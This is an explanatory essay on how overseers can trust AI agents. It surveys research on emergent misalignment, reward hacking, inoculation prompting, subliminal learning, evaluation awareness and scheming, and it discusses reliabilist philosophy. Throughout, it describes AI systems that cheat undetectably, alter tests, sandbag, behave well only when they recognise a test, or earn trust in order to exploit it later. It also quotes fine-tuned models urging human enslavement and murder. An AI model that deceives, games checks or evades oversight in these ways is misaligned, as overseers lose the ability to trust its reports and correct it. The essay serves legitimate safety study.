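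The overseer tests y by sending it to the first box and checking whether x comes back, which it does in both cases. To show that the agent cheated, the overseer has to find a key for which the second box returns y. There are 2^80 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^24, and trying them all at a billion queries per second would take about 38 million years. If the agent cheated, the overseer might happen to find such a key early, but it can't rule out cheating without trying every key. A complete list of the agent's queries would immediately show whether it used the second box.

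One response is to deter cheating instead of trying to detect it reliably. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would reveal the concealment. In the oracle model, that set is the list of all possible keys. An overseer who tries one key at random will almost never catch the agent, but could threaten a penalty large enough to make up for the low odds. With 2^80 keys, the penalty would have to be more than 2^80 times what the agent gains by cheating. Saunders also has to assume that the agent correctly understands this reward scheme, which is a strong assumption because the agent will almost never experience the penalty.

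The oracle model is about a single output, and the overseer needs a record of how that output was produced. How the agent learned to cheat doesn't matter unless it memorised the older picture in training, in which case the overseer may have to search the training data for the source.

### The same code for different reasons

Training on one task can also affect what an agent does on others. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

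They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to, while the original model hardly ever did. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the researchers' questions that had nothing to do with programming, compared with 0% for the original model. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a woman who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. El País's *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) gives a misalignment rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues, whose work was published in *Nature* in January 2026, call this "emergent misalignment".

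Betley and colleagues used controls to test whether the flawed code alone caused the misalignment. They trained other copies of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. They also trained copies on secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the original experiments found no broad misalignment with either dataset, and that the insecure code had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

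The model learned to write the same code in both cases, but it became broadly misaligned only when the user hadn't asked for the flaws. Betley and colleagues think this is because of what the code implies about the assistant. Someone who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user probably has bad intentions, whereas someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it may just be helpful.

The two models behave differently, since one inserts flaws uninvited and the other was trained to insert them on request. An overseer could tell them apart by reading the requests along with the code, but not from the code alone.

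Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that the teaching examples were not as harmless as they had seemed. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on them. When they asked these copies the usual test questions, almost none of the answers were misaligned. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing class materials, similar to the messages in the training data, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

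Even with the harmless explanation, then, GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment in situations that resembled the training. Later work has given stronger support to the original finding about insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues cite studies that produced emergent misalignment in smaller models trained on bad advice and in models that reason step by step before they answer.

### Permission to cheat

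Few developers would deliberately train a commercial model to write insecure code, but developers can easily reward cheating by accident. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might instead alter the tests that check whether the program works.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also lead to emergent misalignment. They trained models with reinforcement learning in the kind of programming environments that Anthropic uses for its products. They then tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they showed 75 to 90% less emergent misalignment when tested without those instructions. The researchers said that Anthropic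 had started using the technique to train its Claude models.

They suggest that models learn from their original training text that cheating goes along with other bad behaviour, so rewarding a model for cheating also strengthens that other behaviour. If the instructions allow the cheating, it breaks no rule, and the model has less reason to associate it with other bad behaviour.

If this is right, two models could cheat equally often on programming tasks but differ greatly in how safe they are elsewhere. An overseer who had seen only the cheating couldn't tell which model was safer, but a record of the training instructions would at least provide a clue.

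However, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave some misalignment in place. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without this instruction, the model did much better than one trained without inoculation. But it still gave misaligned answers under some quite different instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

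The difference may be partly because MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their models on the models' own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on obviously wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that called for wrong answers. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of the test questions when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 21.6% after training on a different model's answers. The questions, the instruction and the type of answer were the same, so the source of the answers apparently caused the gap. The source mattered much less for Qwen3-32B.

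Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 18.4% under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers. The rate was 3.1% when the other model reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reasoning throughout. They also rewrote finished episodes to include permission and fine-tuned a model on them, but this failed to prevent misalignment.

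Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their experiments neither replicate nor refute Anthropic's main result. But the experiments give a reason to test inoculated models with the inoculation prompt, or something similar, as well as without it.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In the experiments described so far, someone who read the training data could have seen the flawed code or the cheating. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case where reading the data would reveal nothing. They studied distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model.

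Researchers gave GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a liking for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the lists, and asked it for its favourite animal. Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, which covers the *Nature* version of the study from April 2026, reports that the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees. When the teacher was misaligned, the student became misaligned too and encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. They call the effect "subliminal learning".

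The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. An example with two parameters, a and b, shows why that could matter. Suppose a model's tendency to write the number 7 is a + b, and its tendency to name owls is a. Someone raises the teacher's a by 1, so the teacher names owls more often and, as a side effect, writes more sevens. The student starts from the original values and is trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write sevens. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, because both have the same effect on that tendency, and stops when each has gone up by 0.5. This also raises the student's tendency to name owls by 0.5. If the student came from a different base model, in which the tendency to name owls was a − b, the same training would leave that tendency unchanged.

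Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for teachers and students with the same starting parameters. Let Δ be a small change to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that shows how much each parameter affects each output. In the simplest case, the student's first update is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The part of the update that points along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or gets no closer, whatever the training examples are about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over.

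Later studies looked for the mechanism in full-sized language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the values the teacher computes internally. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost nothing carried over to the student. They could also predict which preferences would transfer by adding the vector directly. For four animals, this never made the model prefer the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from the numbers either.

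The effect may not be very robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

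Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found subliminal learning in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all of its parameters. They also found it between models that had different starting parameters, training data, sizes or architectures, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, though it helps a lot. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

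Much of the hidden signal in the small model was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept the same frequencies, students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, though only 5 to 36% in another family of models, OLMo. An overseer could in principle notice that some numbers appear unusually often, but would still have to work out that this is connected to elephants.

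According to Hughes (2026) in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Cloud and colleagues concluded that safety testing may have to consider where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. They acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and that it is unclear how more complex traits would transfer.

Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained several teachers to prefer bears, using documents that said people love bears the most. Some teachers were trained on documents with these statements at the start, and others on documents with them at the end. Both groups came to prefer bears about equally strongly, but the first group passed on much less of the preference when used to train students. In another comparison, first-person documents gave teachers a stronger preference than third-person documents did, but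 those teachers' students acquired less of it.

An overseer who had measured only how much each teacher liked bears would therefore have made the wrong prediction about its students. The experiment used small models and a trivial preference, but it tests this section's question unusually directly, because the teachers scored about the same but had learned in different ways.

### Were the tests just too narrow?

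A sceptic could reply that none of this requires knowing a model's history. These experiments all detected the problem by looking at behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues exposed the misaligned teaching models by asking them questions, and anyone could have asked the students in the owl experiment about their favourite animal. Even the two groups of bear-loving teachers must have differed in the probabilities they gave to words, since that was all their students had to learn from. If two models give the same outputs for every input, their history makes no difference to what they will do next. On this view, the original tests were too narrow, and overseers should use better ones.

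This is correct as far as it goes, and it is a good reason not to treat a model's history as a kind of evidence that can override everything else. But an overseer can't test every input and has to choose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on several mixtures of harmful and harmless data, and in each case ordinary questions revealed little or nothing:

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
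|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fishing, seafood or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% when the answer had to be a Python string |
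| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |

On ordinary questions, the GPT-4o model trained on the poisonous recipes looked the same as the original GPT-4o, and it did just as well on a standard test of truthfulness. An overseer could not have told the two apart by collecting more good answers to such questions, but one who knew about the recipes would have thought to ask about fish.

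That knowledge can greatly reduce the testing an overseer needs to do. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer 7.1% of the time when a certain cue is present and never otherwise, roughly like the GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples. An overseer who knows the cue can put it in every question and have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer in 40 questions. If the overseer doesn't know the cue, and it happens to appear in one of every 10,000 test questions, the overseer needs about 400,000 questions for the same chance, and someone has to read all the answers.

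Broader tests help, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used a fairly broad set. After they gave their reward-hacking models standard safety training, the misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. Testers who used only the chat-like tests would have declared the model safe. Adding the agent tests would have let them catch the problem without knowing anything about the model's training.

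Other cues are much harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used a peculiar answer format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, nine of the ten inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When given the inoculation prompt, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Results varied widely between models with the same training, and far fewer prompts triggered the behaviour in models trained with a different inoculation prompt.

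Dubiński and colleagues conclude that testers who don't know about the harmful data are unlikely to guess the cues, and that an exhaustive search for them may be impractical. They suggest either making standard tests as broad as possible or using tools that draw on the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviour. Auditors searching a model for a hidden objective have the same problem of knowing where to look. Cryptographic theory shows that no feasible amount of testing will find some deliberately implanted behaviours.

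The objection is much weaker against the plagiarism example, because further tests could show that an agent often copies but not whether it copied a particular picture.

An overseer can have all the training data and still not know what effect it will have. Betley and colleagues wrote the training examples themselves, but in their tests they missed the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later found in GPT-4.1. In the owl experiment, an overseer could have read every list of numbers without learning anything about owls. Knowing which model had written the lists, and asking that model about its favourite animal, would have been more useful.

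## Does a good track record justify trusting a method nobody understands?

If even the people who wrote a model's training data can't predict what it will do, an overseer might judge the model by its track record instead of by how it was trained. Doctors already do this with some medicines. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

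The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often don't know them, and explanations have misled them. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory implied that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because the people taking it had more lung cancer and deaths than the control group. London concludes that hospitals should prefer an accurate system to a less accurate one they can explain, as long as someone has tested the accurate system on the task they want it for.

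He illustrates that condition with a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It correctly rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. But a hospital that used the same predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have put asthmatics in danger. The network's record justifies trusting its predictions only for patients who get the usual treatment.

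Critics of London reply that a doctor has to interpret the prediction and a patient has to accept it, so a less accurate system that both understand might do more good. This is a fair point about hospitals, but it doesn't affect whether a track record is good evidence that the system's answers are right.

The comparison with medicines is less favourable to AI in two other ways. First, a drug's track record applies to a substance made in a particular way, and a manufacturer that changes the process may have to show that the new pills are equivalent to the old ones. Developers often retrain a model that already has a track record, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that a small amount of training can change its behaviour in unexpected areas. Second, aspirin has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI agent may behave differently when it is being studied.

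### Reliable processes and opaque ones

Philosophers call the general idea behind London's argument reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the idea's best-known form to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Eyesight and memory usually qualify, while wishful thinking doesn't. Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it has to be well above half.

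On this theory, people can have justified beliefs without knowing why their methods work. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who opposes such views, as saying that they require a reason why the belief is likely to be true but don't require the believer to grasp it. Goldman thinks the origin of a belief still matters, even if the believer doesn't know it, because two people can hold the same belief and only one of them be justified, depending on how they arrived at it.

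Computers make the question more pressing. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters for whether its result is justified. It is "essentially" opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of it. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many steps for any person or group to follow. Humphreys argues that people therefore have to find ways to evaluate scientific methods that exceed human abilities. He is concerned with the computation that leads to a result. For an AI agent, that is the process that produces its output, but the millions of updates made during training are just as far beyond what a person could follow.

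Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply a version of reliabilism to simulations. They borrow Goldman's example of a reliable espresso machine. If it made a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which you couldn't expect if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck. Similarly, researchers can believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't follow its steps.

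However, Durán and Formanek require more than Goldman did, because researchers must also have reasons to think that the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that stay the same across different models.
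- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

They don't say how much each source should count, and they admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends this approach to algorithms in general, but one of its reasons for trusting a method is missing for neural networks. Someone who simulates the air flowing over a wing starts from equations and can verify that the program solves them. Nobody has equations for how to answer a legal question, so an overseer can't verify a language model in this sense and has to rely more on validation and the model's record.

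### One serious error

Humphreys favours a version of reliabilism but has since raised an objection to it. According to Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Humphreys thinks a single error can be so bad that people should stop considering an algorithm reliable, even if the error barely changes its success rate.

Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed while converting a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, because the number was larger than the maximum of 32,767. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it was compatible with Ariane 5, which flew differently.

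Durán defends reliabilism by separating random errors from systematic ones. If an error doesn't recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and people can keep trusting the algorithm. If it does recur, something is wrong with their reasons for trusting it. They may have relied on a test that holds only in some conditions, such as a test of a face-recognition system's accuracy done before people started wearing masks. They may have relied on the wrong evidence, as with a network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy but contained no concept of criminality. Or they may have left something out, as when the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

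This is a reasonable way to repair trust after an accident, but it is less useful beforehand. A reviewer of Durán's paper pointed out that a rocket can't explode twice to show that the first explosion was systematic. Durán replied that Ariane 5 was a case of relying on the wrong evidence. But to see this before the launch, someone would have had to know that the software came from another rocket and ask what had changed.

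The Ariane engineers also faced a version of what philosophers call the generality problem. Any process belongs to many categories, and its success rate depends on which one you choose. The software was reliable on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The GPT-4.1 model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code had a good record on ordinary questions but a bad one on questions that called for a Python string. Before citing a model's record, an overseer has to decide which cases the record covers, and knowing about the insecure code would help them decide.

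### The clairvoyant

BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. He imagines a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that such a power is possible. One day this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York City. A simple reliabilist has to call the belief justified, because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks this is clearly wrong, because Norman has no reason to think the belief is true.

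The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by comparing their sources with mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so Norman's belief seems unjustified to people even though they are told his power works. Jack Lyons gives origins a larger role. He thinks a belief that doesn't come from reasoning is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power sounds more like the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank, so on this view his belief seems unjustified.

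Others reject BonJour's argument itself. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that BonJour wrongly treats a person's point of view as easy to separate from their psychological processes. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks the argument depends on a questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible.

An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because they can keep a record of how often the method is right, which Norman didn't do. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system have to assess whether it is trustworthy, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. If Norman had written down a hundred of his beliefs about where the President was and found them all confirmed in the newspapers, he would have had good reason to trust the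 next one. But suppose his power also gave him beliefs about the President's secret thoughts. He could never check those, and it isn't obvious how much the hundred successes would support them.

### What more checks cannot settle

Christiano discusses the same problem using Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who often stated theorems without proving them. Suppose someone checks many of Ramanujan's claims, finds proofs for all of them, and then hears a claim that nobody can prove. Christiano thinks they can often trust it "because it works". They can do this without knowing where the intuition came from, but they need to compare the hypothesis that it produces truths with the hypothesis that it produces truths only where they can check.

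Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times as probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis as under the second. Both of these hypotheses predict that the process will pass every check, so the multiplier is 1. If the odds were 10 to 1 at the start, they are still 10 to 1 after a million passed checks.

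Checks do rule out other hypotheses. Suppose the overseer starts out 98.9% sure that the process is just guessing and will get each yes-or-no question right half the time:

| Checks passed | It outputs truths | It outputs truths only where I can check | It guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 9.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | Practically 0% |

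The first 20 of the 1,000 checks provide almost all the information. The checks also make the unwanted hypothesis about 90 times as likely as it was at the start, because that hypothesis also predicted the successes.

Christiano's argument therefore depends on the starting odds, known as the prior. The usual reason to favour the first hypothesis is that it is simpler, since the second adds an exception that has to begin exactly where one person's ability to check ends. Ramanujan's intuition is unlikely to have stopped working at the point where his colleagues could no longer prove his results. One way to quantify this is to halve a hypothesis's prior for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. If describing the exception takes ten more digits, the starting odds against the second hypothesis are 1,024 to 1.

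But the prior should also depend on how the process came about. Suppose developers train a model by rewarding it whenever human raters think its answer is true. The raters can't correct false answers that they believe. "It outputs whatever the raters would accept" is then a natural result of the training, and not much more complicated than "it outputs truths". Ramanujan and the model could have identical records and still deserve different priors. To see this, the overseer would need to know what the developers rewarded, but not every training update.

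Wei Dai doubted that this reasoning was safe enough. He suggested that the second hypothesis could have a probability of almost 50%, and pointed out that iterated amplification might have to rely on such probabilities many times. If an overseer makes ten independent bets of this kind, the chance of winning all ten is less than 0.1% at even odds, 39% at odds of 10 to 1, and 99% at odds of 1,000 to 1. The stages of iterated amplification wouldn't be independent, because each model helps to train the next, but the figures show how much the prior matters.

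Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also thought that a process that is right only in the cases people check would probably not be catastrophic. It would get some questions wrong, which could be harmful, but its mistakes wouldn't serve any goal. He thought it would become catastrophic if the process were optimising to push the system off course.

### An agent that earns trust in order to use it

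Christiano says the inference from past success fails if the process is itself an agent that outputs truths to gain people's trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Similarly, a fraudster may repay several small loans on time to get a large one. The lender can't tell the fraudster from an honest borrower using the repayment records, even though they are accurate.

The argument from simplicity is also weaker here. For Ramanujan's intuition, the exception was an arbitrary addition. An agent with a hidden objective and a good understanding of its situation could work out what the overseer can check, so a description of the agent would not need to state the exception separately. Its errors would also be concentrated where they helped it most, rather than scattered among the unchecked cases.

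Christiano concludes that the overseer of such a process needs to know what is going on inside it, because its outputs don't show this. This requirement is much stronger than the one he sets for an intuition that simply works, because of what the process might be. But the overseer may have to decide which of the two they are dealing with when either could have produced the same perfect record.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

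Even if an agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, a clean record puts only a limited bound on how often it fails. Suppose an agent fails independently on each task with probability p. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so an overseer who has seen n trials and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

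Three hundred successes therefore support a limit of 1%. To show that a failure happens no more than once in a million tasks, the overseer needs about three million successes. At one minute each, reviewing them would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single failure in n tasks raises the limit to about 4.7/n. An agent that does a million tasks a day could meet the one-in-a-million standard and still fail about once a day. This is partly why some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's weights.

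London's advice works well for medical scans partly because an error rate of a few percent can be an improvement on human doctors. A few hundred or a few thousand scans are enough to establish an error rate that size. For an agent that could do something disastrous, the acceptable rate may be so low that no practical number of tests could establish it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the tasks the agent will do. Three million flights of Ariane 4 would not have shown that its software was safe on Ariane 5.

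### Tests that the agent can recognise

Tests of AI agents can be unrepresentative because agents can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles that forbid such behaviour. Across 26 kinds of tests that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

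But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably evaluating them. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

This has already limited what outside testers can conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model in February 2026, says that Apollo Research tested early versions and saw no blatant misalignment. However, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

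Evaluation awareness makes good results harder to interpret. It isn't evidence of a hidden objective, because a well-behaved model can also notice that a scenario looks artificial and say so. But suppose an agent would misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it recognises 99% of tests. Three million passed tests would then include only about 30,000 that it took to be real. The upper limit on its failure rate in real situations would be about one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. An overseer usually can't calculate even this limit without knowing how many tests the agent recognised.

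More realistic tests help, and so do records of the agent's actual work. But an agent that is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave may not have had one yet. If it has only had access to harmless files, its behavior with them isn't representative of what it would do with a hospital's records.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

An overseer who can't check an answer could ask how much to trust whatever produced it. In a 2025 essay about automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which looks at the result, from process-focused evaluation, which looks at where the result came from. To judge a textbook on string theory, a physicist might read the arguments, while a non-physicist might look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith's "process" includes both the AI and the way its developers created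 it, so it covers how an agent produces its answers and how it acquired its capabilities.

In practice, people combine checking what someone produces with what they know about that person. Suppose a murder suspect gives the police a detailed and consistent account of where he was that night. The detail is evidence for his story because the police don't think he could invent so much and keep it consistent. A superintelligence could do that easily, so the same story from one would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee hid on purpose. The review can still be good enough if the manager has reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

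Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about generalisation, namely how an AI that does well on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. He suggests an experiment with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where the overseer can check levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. The developers train the model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence it will also do well on level 3. Researchers ask a similar question when they study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and can outperform it.

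Testing the model at level 2 gives better evidence than more tests at level 1, because it can distinguish a model that has learned physics in general from one that has learned only how to pass level 1. Suppose the overseer starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the model is the first type, and that the first type would get every level 2 problem right while the second would get each one right half the time. Ten correct answers at level 2 multiply the odds by 1,024, to more than 10,000 to 1. The experiment works only if the overseer knows what the developers trained the model on. If level 2 problems were also in the training data, the ten correct answers would show much less.

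Level 3 might still differ from level 2 in an important way. For example, a model could be sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. At level 2 the overseer would see that some of its answers were wrong, but at level 3 a flattering mistake could look like a good answer. Researchers could test for this by comparing the judgements of experts and less knowledgeable people on the same questions, and seeing whether the model's answers change to suit whoever is checking.

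Carlsmith also suggests training a model to imitate a particular trusted researcher and testing whether it continues to act like that person on new tasks. If it does, people might trust its work in areas where they can't evaluate the results. He considers it an open question whether this would work, but thinks experiments on behaviour could help answer it.

Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be very powerful, even without much insight into a model's internals, provided the model isn't scheming. A scheming model, which behaves well to gain power later, could do well on level 2 because it realises the overseer can check that level. The odds of 10,000 to 1 were against a model that had learned only to pass level 1, so they don't apply to a scheming model. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming an especially important part of process-focused evaluation. He wants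 researchers to look for evidence of a model's thoughts and motivations as well as its behaviour, though he warns that some models might be able to manipulate that evidence too.

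## Must the overseer know everything the agent knows?

Christiano thinks an overseer has to know what is going on inside an agent, because a scheming agent can have the same record as an honest one. He doesn't require the overseer to retrace the agent's training. If an agent knows that a program contains a backdoor, a hidden way for attackers to get in, the overseer has to know that too. It makes no difference whether the agent learned to recognise backdoors from textbooks, by trial and error or from another AI system.

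This standard falls between checking outputs and following the training, but it is still very demanding, because the agent may know things that nobody has thought to ask about. To find out whether any overseer could meet it, Christiano had to define what it means for a program to know something, and for an overseer to know at least as much. He calls his attempt at a definition, ascription universality, preliminary.

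### What a program believes

Christiano finds out what the overseer believes by asking it. If it answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), it believes that there probably are. This wouldn't work for a liar or for someone who didn't understand English.

The agent might not answer honestly, so *Towards formalizing universality* lists other ways to work out what it believes. One is to assume it is trying to achieve something. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Another is to ask how its output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. In a sense, the program then knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure anyone can make this precise, since 113,327 could not have failed to be prime.

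These methods can give different answers. For example, a chess program's moves imply different beliefs depending on whether it is trying to win or to play like a human. Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, but requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method finds in the agent. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work of finding the answer itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to conclude that it knows the theorem. Christiano says this distinction is the least formal part of his definition.

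### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Even an overseer that knows more than the agent cannot have every estimate closer to the truth than the agent's, because true information can make an estimate worse. Suppose a die has landed on 6. Someone who learns only that the number is even will raise their probability that it is 2 from 1/6 to 1/3.

Christiano asks instead whose estimates an observer would trust. The observer could be a developer who is deciding whether to rely on the overseer. His condition uses these symbols:

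- X is any quantity that can't be infinitely large or small. For example, X could be 1 if a program has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't.
- 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X, and 𝔼²[X] is the agent's.
- 𝔼[X] is the observer's estimate of X.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is some information about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, such as "the overseer says 10% and the agent says 90%".
- The vertical bar means "given".

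The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every X and every suitable Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, the observer can adopt the overseer's estimate, and learning what the agent believes never gives the observer a reason to depart from it.

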